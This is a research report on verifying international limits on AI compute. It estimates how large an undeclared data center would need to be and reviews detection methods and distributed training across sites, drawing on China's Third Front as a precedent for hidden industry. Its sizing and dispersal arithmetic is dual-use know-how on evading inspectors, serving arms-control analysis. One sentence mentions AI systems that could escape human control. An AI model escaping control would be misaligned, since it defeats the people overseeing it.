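# Hidden and hardened strategic industry and the verification of limits on AI compute

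## Why limits on AI compute need proof that nothing is hidden

AI compute means the specialized chips, and the data centers that hold them, used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Researchers have proposed that states agree to limit it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles. The aim is usually to slow or stop work on systems that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, or that could escape human control. Such an agreement would hold only if each party could check on the others. If a state kept to the limit while a rival secretly trained bigger models, it would put itself at a disadvantage and remove little of the danger. States have built secret uranium enrichment plants in the past, so they might build secret data centers too.

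### Chips, data centers and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Analysts commonly add up the computing power of chips of different makes and ages in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Fast cables link chips into a cluster, which can work on a single job. A data center is the facility that houses one or more clusters, including its power supply and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes clusters from data centers because a state could hide a cluster inside a known data center.

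A training run is the long calculation that produces a model. The chips repeatedly make predictions about the training data, measure the error and adjust the model's internal numbers. A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on a chip. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful models of that time at about 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run in practice gets perhaps 40 percent of that. Ten thousand H100s would then need about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousand would need nearly ten months. Because a state with fewer chips can reach the same total by waiting longer, it takes some calculation to determine the size of the significant cluster, meaning the smallest undeclared set of chips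 that would defeat the purpose of an agreement.

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. Anyone can copy an algorithm onto a memory stick, but large numbers of chips fill halls and draw power, and few firms can make the advanced ones. The newest generation requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML produces, so an inspector who finds one learns a good deal about what the factory can make. Baker and colleagues also considered whether a verifier might track electricity instead, but electricity has too many other uses.

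A limit on compute is a stand-in for a limit on what models can do, which is what worries people. Algorithms improve, so a given number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year. Baker and colleagues concede that no fixed limit is likely to prevent violations indefinitely, and they see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while states prepare defenses. If the limit has to come down as algorithms improve, smaller hidden sites will be enough to break it, and those are harder to find.

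### Two questions about compliance

The verifier is the state or international body that checks whether a state, called the inspected state, is keeping an agreement. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspected state first declares its large clusters and what it does with them. The verifier then has to find out whether the inspected state uses its declared sites as it says, and whether it has undeclared sites, meaning data centers or chip factories that the agreement required it to report but that it did not report.

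Wasil and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, between unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. Baker and colleagues make finer distinctions. On declared clusters, a state might describe its computations falsely, describe them truthfully and hope nobody notices that they break a rule, or run extra computations without reporting them. It might also use an undeclared cluster, which could stand alone or occupy part of a known data center.

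Researchers have done a good deal of technical work on verifying declared sites, because it is hard to check a computation without exposing the owner's models and data. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley with a similar purpose. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computations are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort.

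A power meter or a network tap provides evidence only about the chips next to it, so even a perfect record at every declared site would not show whether there are chips at undeclared sites, or how many. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors inside laboratories and data centers, and compares an unapproved training run there to a plane trying to leave a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is fair for sites with inspectors, but an undeclared site would have none.

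Baker and colleagues argue that a state that wants to cheat will choose the route on which the verifier is least likely to catch it, so the chance of detection for the whole regime is roughly the lowest chance on any route. If a verifier would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 20 percent of undeclared clusters, a state would cheat with an undeclared cluster and be caught about 20 percent of the time. Raising the detection rate at declared sites to 99 percent would not change that. The rule is approximate, because a state might split a violation into small parts over several routes, or find a hidden site so expensive that it takes a riskier route.

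Inspections at declared sites give some help in the search for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues mention inspecting chips to confirm that none have gone to undeclared data centers. Such counts can be entered in a chip ledger, which records how many of the chips produced have been located, destroyed or gone missing. A large number of missing chips is a reason to start searching, but the ledger doesn't show where to look.

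No search can prove with certainty that a large country contains no undeclared site. Baker and colleagues give 90 percent confidence as an example of what a verifier might accept. Wasil and colleagues ask for reliable warning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, so finding a secret data center after it has finished its training run would be too late.

### Hidden, dispersed and hardened

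A hidden site is one that outsiders do not know about. Compute is dispersed when its owner spreads it over many small sites instead of a few large ones. A hardened site is one built to survive attack, usually underground. These properties can occur separately, though people tend to picture them together, as a secret bunker in a mountain.

A state can bury a facility and still declare it. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Those bases included missile silos, built underground in concrete to survive a nuclear strike. A state might bury a data center for a similar reason. Baker and colleagues raise the worry that an adversary could use declarations as a target list, and they suggest shielding as one remedy, so a state might bury a data center because it had agreed to say where it was.

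A secret facility does not have to be underground. Iran tested uranium-enrichment centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran that passed for a watch factory. An ordinary warehouse with a large enough power connection could hold several thousand AI chips.

Industry can be dispersed without being hidden. Cloud companies rent out computing power from data centers in dozens of places and advertise the locations. Dispersal can also be a preparation for war, as it was in China's Third Front, the campaign that scattered industry across the country's interior from 1964. How much dispersal matters for AI depends on whether scattered chips can do the work of a single large cluster. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train a large model across many data centers with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, rules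 must reach small data centers as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips under one owner as a single cluster, however far apart they are.

A verifier who confuses hidden sites with hardened ones will make mistakes. Digging at a declared site is not evidence of cheating, and a country with no suspicious tunnels may still be hiding compute in a warehouse.

### Methods by the access they need

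In an early survey, Wasil and colleagues sorted ten detection methods by what the verifier needs from others. Some require nothing from the suspected state, some require it to grant access, and some require agreement on how manufacturers build chips.

| What the verifier needs | Methods in Wasil and colleagues | Use against an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation from the inspected state | Satellite and aerial images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence, whistleblowers | Can point to a site that nobody has declared |
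| Entry to facilities | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | Routine visits cover declared sites; a short-notice inspection can test a suspicion elsewhere |
| Agreed features in the chips | Location tracking, automatic reports of forbidden uses | Can reveal a chip that has left its declared site, but not an older chip without the feature |

Wasil and colleagues call everything in the top row "national technical means". This report uses the phrase in the narrower sense more common in arms control, to mean a state's own satellites and other sensors, used without the inspected state's help. Whistleblowers fit the top row awkwardly. An insider may volunteer information without the state's consent, but Wasil and colleagues point out that a determined state could cut its employees off from the verifier. They suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy, but these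 require access.

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six "layers" by where the evidence comes from: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that record quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that depend on people need comparatively little preparation, but the hardware layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until engineers solve a long list of problems.

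Baker and colleagues leave satellite images off their list of six verification layers and treat them as a less robust supplement, while Wasil and colleagues put remote sensing first among their methods. The two groups disagree less than it appears, because a layer has to serve every purpose of verification, including discovering what code ran on a declared cluster. Satellite images cannot show that, but they are much better suited to showing whether a building exists. Harack and colleagues similarly say that unilateral methods reveal little about a state's computations but can show the broad shape of its investment in compute and power.

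A verifier cannot ask to enter a building it doesn't know exists, so it must first search for undeclared sites using methods that need no permission. Inspections can follow once a site is suspected. The model for these is the challenge inspection, which a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request at short notice.

### The politics in late 2026

No treaty limiting AI compute is in force as of early December 2026. Such a treaty would mean little without the United States and China, which have been discussing AI in much looser terms. At the White House on September 24, Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two governments nevertheless agreed that week on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*,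 2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They also agreed that a human must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These reports mention no agreed cap on chips or training runs.

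American export controls limit China's access to compute. The Commerce Department tightened them days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the new restrictions cover overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy under license, and that Chinese orders for it are few as China tries to build its own chip industry. The United States imposes these controls unilaterally, and China has promised nothing and admits no inspectors under them. But Chinese chipmaking matters to any future treaty, because a verifier would have to look for undeclared chip factories as well as undeclared data centers.

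Among the proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes closest to a compute treaty. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the FLOP used in training runs, prohibit certain research, and verify the caps by tracking chips and checking their use. According to the paper, the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but the political will is missing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with rules inside the United States and extending them abroad. Plans of this kind often limit research to less than 20 percent of compute, according to ptd's *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), and a percentage cap can be applied only if the total is known.

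Others would limit AI capability instead of compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports the idea but asks who would measure and monitor such limits. Hidden sites would still be a problem, because a developer could build a model that exceeds the limit in an undeclared data center, where outsiders could not test it.

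Interest in verification has grown inside the AI industry. In July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that asked the US government to support an international effort (Willison, 2026). They wanted tools to verify that a slowdown was happening (Fortune, 2026). Governments have so far concentrated on testing, which works on models whose makers come forward. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Three bills now before the US Congress would set up a regulator with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

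*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* holds that a joint slowdown is already technically possible and lacks only political will. That view is defensible for declared sites, but an argument about inspectors in known laboratories does not support the much bolder claim that undeclared sites can be verified too. The political obstacle is also real. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement unlikely and cooperation on the worst risks more promising. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. A state that signed under such pressure would have more reason than most to hide some of its compute.

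## How large a hidden AI data center would have to be

A verifier has to know what size of undeclared site to look for before choosing how to look. A search that finds every 100-megawatt site but misses every 5-megawatt site would be good enough for some agreements and useless for others. Calculating the relevant size takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and most of the disagreement is about which numbers to use.

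### From operations to megawatts

An inspected state that wanted to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would need a cluster that performs about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. Such a run would be ten times the size of the largest runs that Wasil and colleagues described in 2024.

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the share of its top speed that a chip really achieves is its utilization. An H100, with a top speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, contributes about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones at 40 percent utilization. The number of chips follows:

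chips = total FLOP ÷ (seconds × top speed per chip × utilization)

A hidden data center would need about 29,000 H100s. If each draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, the site would need about 38 megawatts.

The figures for a real machine are similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collects data on some 500 large systems. The leading one in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, a combined top speed of 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations a second and a power need of about 300 megawatts. That is 10¹⁵ operations a second and 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At the same power per chip, the hypothetical site would need 44 megawatts instead of 38. Colossus could finish the whole run in about two weeks. Its hardware cost about $7 billion, so 29,000 chips at the same price per chip would cost about $1 billion, which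 a large state could easily afford.

Two of the inputs, utilization and numerical precision, are less certain than they appear. Utilization varies from run to run. At 30 percent the state needs 39,000 chips, and at 50 percent it needs 23,000. The speeds above are for 16-bit numbers, but an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a developer who can train in 8 bits needs only about half as many chips for the same number of operations. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, according to the forum writer Vladimir Nesov in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). An agreement that caps FLOP would therefore have to specify the numerical precision.

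### Longer runs, better chips, better algorithms

The 38-megawatt figure is a starting point, and almost everything that can change will push it down.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days on H100s | 29,000 | 29,000 | 38 MW |
| The same run in 300 days | 9,800 | 9,800 | 13 MW |
| The 100-day run on B200s | 13,000 | 29,000 | 26 MW |
| The 100-day run on H100s after a sixfold gain in algorithms | 4,900 | 4,900 | 6 MW |
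| All three changes together | 700 | 1,600 | 1.4 MW |

Data centers have been installing the B200, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation, since early 2025. It performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and needs roughly 2 kilowatts with overhead. Switching to it from the H100 cuts the number of chips by more than half but the power by only a third. The count in H100e stays the same because the job has not changed. A verifier who counts chips in H100e can therefore keep the same threshold as hardware improves, while one who looks for electricity use has to keep lowering it. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power leading systems get from each watt grew 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, the power needed for a given run halves in a little under two and a half years. The H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may now buy, has the same top speed as the H100, so the first row of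 the table is about right for a cluster of H200s.

A violator can also use a smaller cluster by training for longer. A run three times as long needs a cluster only a third the size, but long runs become less effective because they rely on older algorithms. Suppose that the state must finish by a fixed date and cannot change its algorithms once the run has started. If algorithms improve by a factor *g* each year, the effective size of a run lasting *t* years is proportional to *t* × *g*⁻ᵗ, which is largest when *t* = 1/ln *g*. The best length is a little under seven months if algorithms improve sixfold each year, and about two and a half years if they improve 1.5-fold. An agreement that slows research therefore makes very long runs on very small clusters more worthwhile. The limit on run length is not strict, because developers can adopt some improvements partway through.

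Algorithmic progress affects the size of the data center far more than any other factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) places models evaluated on different tests on a common scale, and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that requires 29,000 H100s today would require 4,900 in a year, 800 in two years and about 135 in three. Those 135 would fit in a few cabinets and draw less than 0.2 megawatts.

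Extrapolating that far calls for caution because many improvements help large runs much more than small ones, as Davidson discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In an example with invented numbers, a design that activates only part of the model at a time saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A rate of progress measured on the largest runs would then overstate what a few cabinets of chips can do. That rate also comes from years when a fast-growing industry was looking for improvements, which a treaty would presumably change. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, the cluster would shrink by a factor of eight in three years.

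### What frontier models now take

The right target may not be 10²⁶ FLOP. Until this month outsiders could only estimate how much computing went into the leading models. On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) mainly answers OpenAI's proposal for common capability limits, but the number matters at least as much for verification. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that a developer might even stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶.

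IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) notes that two state laws on AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower it to 10²⁵. The article also reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its peers, so the lower threshold might cover more of its own models than of theirs. A verifier would then have to find much smaller data centers, since a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days takes only about 2,900 H100s and 3.8 megawatts.

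The pseudonymous forum writer backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. The disclosure was about *most* models, so the strongest ones may have used more, and Nesov guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Repeating that in 100 days would need about 88,000 H100s and 114 megawatts. Nesov also thinks that, with methods discovered since then, an equally good model would need about a third as much compute, which brings the requirement back to 10²⁶ FLOP.

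These are an outsider's guesses, and Anthropic has not published a figure for each model. Still, both writers could be right. The best model in a given month may need a cluster that is hard to hide, while a year later a model nearly as good may need one that is much easier to hide. Whether that second model would undermine an agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. If the goal is to keep everyone below the level of today's strongest models, a verifier should plan for clusters of about 29,000 H100e now and expect the number to fall. If today's ordinary frontier models are already too dangerous, the verifier should plan for smaller clusters from the start.

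### What one training run leaves out

The calculation so far covers a single successful run by a team that already knows what to do. Developing new models takes much more compute. Researchers test many ideas at small scale, most of which fail. They also use models to write training data for other models. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though the size of any one run has become a poor guide to capability.

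How much more is hard to say. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company spends 66 percent of its compute on research to make models more capable, but the split is an illustration, not data from a real company. Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its own compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and figures of that kind would help answer the question. A secret project could at least do without the chips that a company uses to serve customers.

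Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how experiments limit progress. In this model, software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. The exponents are one researcher's proposal, so they give only a rough estimate. A hidden project with as many researchers as an open one but 1 percent of the compute would progress at about 13 percent of the open project's speed. If AI systems do most of the research, labor also depends on compute, because the AI researchers run on chips, and 1 percent of the compute would give roughly 1 percent of the speed.

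After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, in which they set it problems, score its attempts and adjust it toward the better ones. This second stage can add a great deal to a model's capabilities. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but that o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127. Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ already includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by McCandlish that backslashN reports, so the calculation needs no adjustment for it.

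A state could skip the first stage, though, by starting from an existing model. Many developers publish the finished internal numbers, or weights, of their models, and a state could download one of these or steal a better one. It would then need its hidden chips only for the second stage, because someone else would already have done most of the computation. The formula above would then overestimate the size of the cluster, and a rule that limits only the first stage would miss the violation.

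Once a model exists, the same chips can run it. To write each token (a word or piece of a word), a model performs about two operations for each number it uses. Nesov guesses that one family of Claude models uses about 450 billion numbers per token, which makes 9 × 10¹¹ operations. Running a model uses less of a chip's capacity than training does. At an assumed 10 percent utilization, a cluster of 29,000 H100s would write about 3.2 million tokens a second, enough for about 64,000 copies working at 50 tokens a second each. That would be a large workforce for tasks such as breaking into computer networks. A state that wants to run copies more than it wants to train models might need only stolen weights and a few thousand chips.

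### When a small cluster matters

Some researchers are not very worried about small hidden clusters. The clearest example is the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A scenario describes a deal in which the United States and China keep developing AI under joint supervision. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who helped with the scenario, reports the team's calculation that a state hiding 1.5 percent of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it.

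Greenblatt's model helps explain the reasoning, which is that a secret project that is always behind has little to gain. With 1.5 percent of the open industry's compute and as many researchers, a secret project needs between six and seven years to make the progress that the open industry makes in one. If its research labor shrinks in proportion to its chips, it needs 67 years. The open industry also has far more copies of good models at work, some of them on defenses against whatever the secret project might produce.

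This argument has a weakness, which the Anthropic disclosure makes more serious. Plan A requires developers to share their algorithms publicly, so a secret project would not have to discover them, and its only handicap would be having fewer chips. At sixfold yearly gains, better algorithms make up for a 67-fold shortage of compute in a little over two years. If the open developers have stopped at an agreed ceiling by then, the secret project reaches that ceiling and keeps going. Plan A's defenders can answer that their deal deliberately slows algorithmic progress, and that at 1.5-fold a year catching up takes ten years. That is a fair answer as long as the slowdown happens. One commenter on backslashN's post sensibly concluded that a pause could not last as long as the scenario assumes.

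If an agreement stops all frontier work everywhere, the open industry is no longer ahead of a secret project, and nobody is building defenses with better models. A cluster that would have been trivial beside millions of working chips may then run the most advanced AI project in the world. The project can also become more capable without more chips. If a small secret team improves its algorithms by only 1.5-fold a year, then after ten years its 5,000 chips can do what about 290,000 would have done at the start.

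A complete halt also makes cheating harder in some ways. The secret team has no published research to copy, and if the chip factories have closed, it cannot replace chips that fail. I found no calculation that settles how these effects balance, so it is prudent to set a lower threshold for a halt. If an agreement leaves a large supervised industry running, missing a few thousand H100e is probably tolerable, and a hidden cluster becomes significant at tens of thousands or more. For a halt, the threshold is more like a few thousand, roughly what a 10²⁵ FLOP training run needs to finish in 100 days. Both figures would need regular revision. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that no agreement of this kind can work once a dangerous model can be trained on a university department's hardware, because anybody could be hiding a few scattered machines.

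### Training across distant sites

The discussion so far assumes that the cluster is in one building. A state might prefer to split it among several small ones, but whether it can depends on how much data the sites must exchange.

In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data and computes a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each number in the model. The groups average their gradients, use the result to update the model, and start the next step. For a model with a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, a gradient is 2 terabytes. If a step lasts 20 seconds, the connection between two sites has to carry about 800 gigabits a second. Large cloud companies own fiber lines with that capacity, but ordering one for a lone warehouse would attract attention.

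In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a training method called DiLoCo that needs far less traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the sites exchange and average the changes to their copies. If they do this every 500 steps, they have nearly three hours to send the same 2 terabytes. That requires only 1.6 gigabits a second, and a business can rent a line that fast without raising suspicion.

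This method makes training less efficient. Chips may sit idle during an exchange, and the copies drift apart between exchanges, so each operation contributes somewhat less to the final model. The drift gets worse as the number of sites grows. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers), on up to 112 H100s. It kept the chips busy 83 percent of the time when they were spread across three continents, and 96 percent when all of them were in the United States. The run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In March 2026 Covenant-72B's developers reported training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which they called the largest run of this kind. That took close to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1/200 of 10²⁶.

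Training runs over private fiber have been much larger. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023, using about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates. Distant sites can therefore train a frontier model over excellent connections, while volunteers have trained far smaller models over modest ones. A state would fall somewhere in between, because it would have its own fiber but also a reason to limit its use. The technique is likely to improve even if no one wants to cheat, since Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread training over several locations as single sites run short of power. For planning, I think it is right to adopt the pessimistic assumption of Harack and colleagues that distance will hinder developers little.

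Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly expect that developers who are free to do so will train in a few large data centers, but that violators of a ban would spread out. Their example of a site that could take part in a large joint run has 5,000 chips. If distance between sites wastes 17 percent of the work, as in the INTELLECT-1 run, the 10²⁶ job needs 35,000 H100s instead of 29,000. Seven sites of 5,000 would be enough, each drawing 6.5 megawatts. Sites could be even smaller, because training a trillion-parameter model takes roughly 16 terabytes of memory per copy, which 200 H100s can just about provide, but a run over more than a hundred such sites would suffer badly from drift.

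For declared data centers, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside, which could carry the text a model writes but would be too slow for gradients. Undeclared sites would not have such limits, so the smallest undeclared site worth finding is now much smaller than the significant cluster. Finding one of the seven would still be very useful, because it would prove a violation and give inspectors a place to start. But a verifier who can reliably detect only sites above 30 megawatts might miss all seven. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centers, since seven sites of 5,000 chips leave the same number missing from a chip ledger as one site of 35,000.

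## China's Third Front and what dispersal costs

A state that split a cluster among seven warehouses would be dispersing it as China once dispersed much of its heavy industry, but on a small scale. From 1964 to 1980 the Chinese government built factories, laboratories and railways in the mountains of the interior, in a secret campaign called the Third Front. Historians know a good deal about what the campaign cost, and declassified American reports give some idea of how much of it outsiders noticed at the time.

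### Near mountains, dispersed, concealed

In April 1964 the Chinese General Staff warned that most of the country's industry was in fourteen big coastal cities, where air raids or a nuclear strike could destroy it. *Mao's Third Front*, by the historian Meyskens, recounts that Mao Zedong responded the next month by dividing the country into three zones. The First Front covered the coast and the northwest, and the Second lay just inland from the coast. The Third Front was in the southwest, where China would build a complete heavy-industrial base to retreat to if an enemy occupied the rest of the country.

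The fear had some basis, since the United States was expanding its war in Vietnam and the Soviet Union, by now an enemy, had stationed hundreds of thousands of troops on China's northern border. Even so, Meyskens argues that other leaders, including Deng Xiaoping, wanted to put money into agriculture and the coast, so they gave the plan only partial support until August 1964, when the Gulf of Tonkin incident led the US Congress to authorize military action in Vietnam. Other historians think Mao had wide support from the start.

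The siting rule was to build plants near mountains, disperse them and conceal them, in some cases in caves. Meyskens (2015), in *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China*, suggests that the leadership was preparing for a war against much stronger opponents and chose the same kind of terrain where Communist guerrillas had held out before 1949. Between 1964 and 1980 the campaign took nearly 40 percent of China's budget for new plants and infrastructure, and produced more than 1,000 industrial projects. The official total for spending is about 205 billion yuan. Roughly 15 million people worked on the campaign, and nearly 400 state firms moved inland from coastal cities.

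The Third Front also spread well beyond the southwest. Provinces nearer the coast had to build backup arms factories in their own mountains, a program that *Afterlives of the Third Front* (2024) calls the Small Third Front. Shandong, for example, moved 16 machinery factories from its coastal cities to its interior (Naughton 2024, *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years*). Some plants of the main program stood on the outskirts of cities, so a search limited to remote gorges would have missed them.

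### A truck plant in the valleys

The Second Auto Works made trucks, so its history is easier to trace than a weapons plant's. Officials first planned to build it in Wuhan, an industrial city on the Yangtze, but chose Shiyan, in northwestern Hubei province. Time's *False Alarm* describes Shiyan as a place with at least 80 deep valleys, four hours by train from Wuhan. Doubts about the site led the machinery ministry to review the decision again during the Cultural Revolution, according to CarNewsChina, and construction started in earnest only in 1969.

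The state gave the project its best people and equipment. Workers at the First Auto Works in Changchun competed for places, and some of China's most sophisticated machinery went to Shiyan. Naughton points out that the real cost was therefore higher than a count of workers and machines would suggest. The workshops stood in different valleys, so parts had to travel between them before assembly. Regular production of a military truck began in 1975, about six years after construction began. The First Auto Works, which China built in a city with Soviet help, had taken three years. Dispersal doesn't explain all of the difference, because China built the second plant without Soviet help and during years of political chaos.

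Naughton writes that the plant produced very few trucks in the mountains and that the whole enterprise eventually moved to Wuhan. This seems a little too bleak. Tang, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, writes that the company (now called Dongfeng) moved its passenger-car assembly to Wuhan in 2003 but left its commercial truck plant in Shiyan. In both accounts, the company moved the growing part of its business out of the mountains.

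### A reactor inside a mountain

Project 816 was much more secret. The government approved it in 1966, and the army began digging in 1967 near the village of Baitao in Fuling, now a district of Chongqing. The mountain was to hold nuclear reactors to make plutonium for bombs and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. Smithsonian Magazine reports that about 60,000 soldiers dug out the site and at least 70 people died. Wen's *World's largest underground nuclear plant in China's Chongqing* puts the total area of the caves at 104,000 square meters.

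The project never made any plutonium. The government suspended it in 1982 and canceled it two years later, when it was about 85 percent complete and had cost 740 million yuan.

A sister project shows how much the digging slowed 816. Swegle and Yeaw (2021), in *China's Historical Plutonium Production*, describe the 821 Plant, another Third Front site, which China built in a ravine in Sichuan instead of a cave. Construction began in October 1969, two and a half years after 816. The reactor started in December 1973 and reached stable full power in October 1974, five years after construction began. The 816 plant, inside a mountain, was still unfinished after fifteen years. Swegle and Yeaw attribute its cancellation to delays in the underground construction. I think China also had less reason to hurry once 821 was running. By the 1980s, it also felt less threatened and was turning its nuclear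 industry toward civilian work.

China kept 816 secret very successfully, though. *The Nuclear Secret Under Chongqing's Mountains* (Zheng, 2022) quotes a local driver who knew nothing of the plant until the government revealed it in 2002. (The Federation of American Scientists' *Former Chinese Nuclear Site Now a Tourist Attraction* gives 2003 as another possible date.) Even then, the news spread slowly. When the site opened to tourists in April 2010, Podvig (2010), a specialist in nuclear materials, wrote that it was another plutonium production site in addition to the two previously known in China.

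Project 816 never ran, so it never released the heat and gases of an operating reactor, and no plutonium from it ever entered a weapon. It therefore does not show that a state can hide a working plutonium plant for 35 years. But tens of thousands of soldiers knew that they were digging something very large, and word of it still did not reach the outside public, which verifiers should consider before they count on insiders to talk.

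### What American intelligence saw

China had stopped publishing useful economic statistics by the early 1960s. The United States had few spies there, but it had spy planes and, from 1960, photographic satellites. Goldberg judged in *Chinese Industry From Air* (1967), an article in the CIA's journal, that aerial photographs alone gave only a minimal basis for estimating Chinese industry. They became much more useful when analysts combined them with older data and scraps of information from other sources.

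In practice, analysts often started from a scrap of information. After reports of new construction near Peng Hsien in Sichuan, CIA analysts searched photographs of the area within 25 miles of the city. CIA's *Construction Activity Peng Hsien, Communist China* (1965) records that they found a new factory on what had recently been farmland. They guessed that it was for some kind of light fabrication but did not know what it made. CIA's *Search for Guided Missile/Nuclear Energy Activity, Chang-Chih, China* (1965) comes from a series of similar searches in places where someone had reported military engineers.

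Railways were another clue. The CIA's *Communist China* (1971) concluded that one purpose of the new lines was to disperse industry. CIA analysts also spotted a major industrial complex at the end of a short branch line on the Yunnan–Sichuan border. It was almost certainly the Panzhihua steelworks, a centerpiece of the Third Front. But they saw little industry along the planned line from Wuhan to Chongqing, although builders had been at work since 1969 in Shiyan, which is on the route.

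They had corrected this within two years. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Developments in Hupeh Province, China* (1973) used photographs from the last three months of 1972, with cloud-free coverage of 90 percent of the province. The analysts listed 43 new or expanding industrial installations, many of them scattered through mountain valleys that gave "natural concealment and protection". The largest covered about 45 square nautical miles (154 square kilometers) and had more than 140 large buildings. Its name and coordinates match Shiyan, so it was very probably the Second Auto Works.

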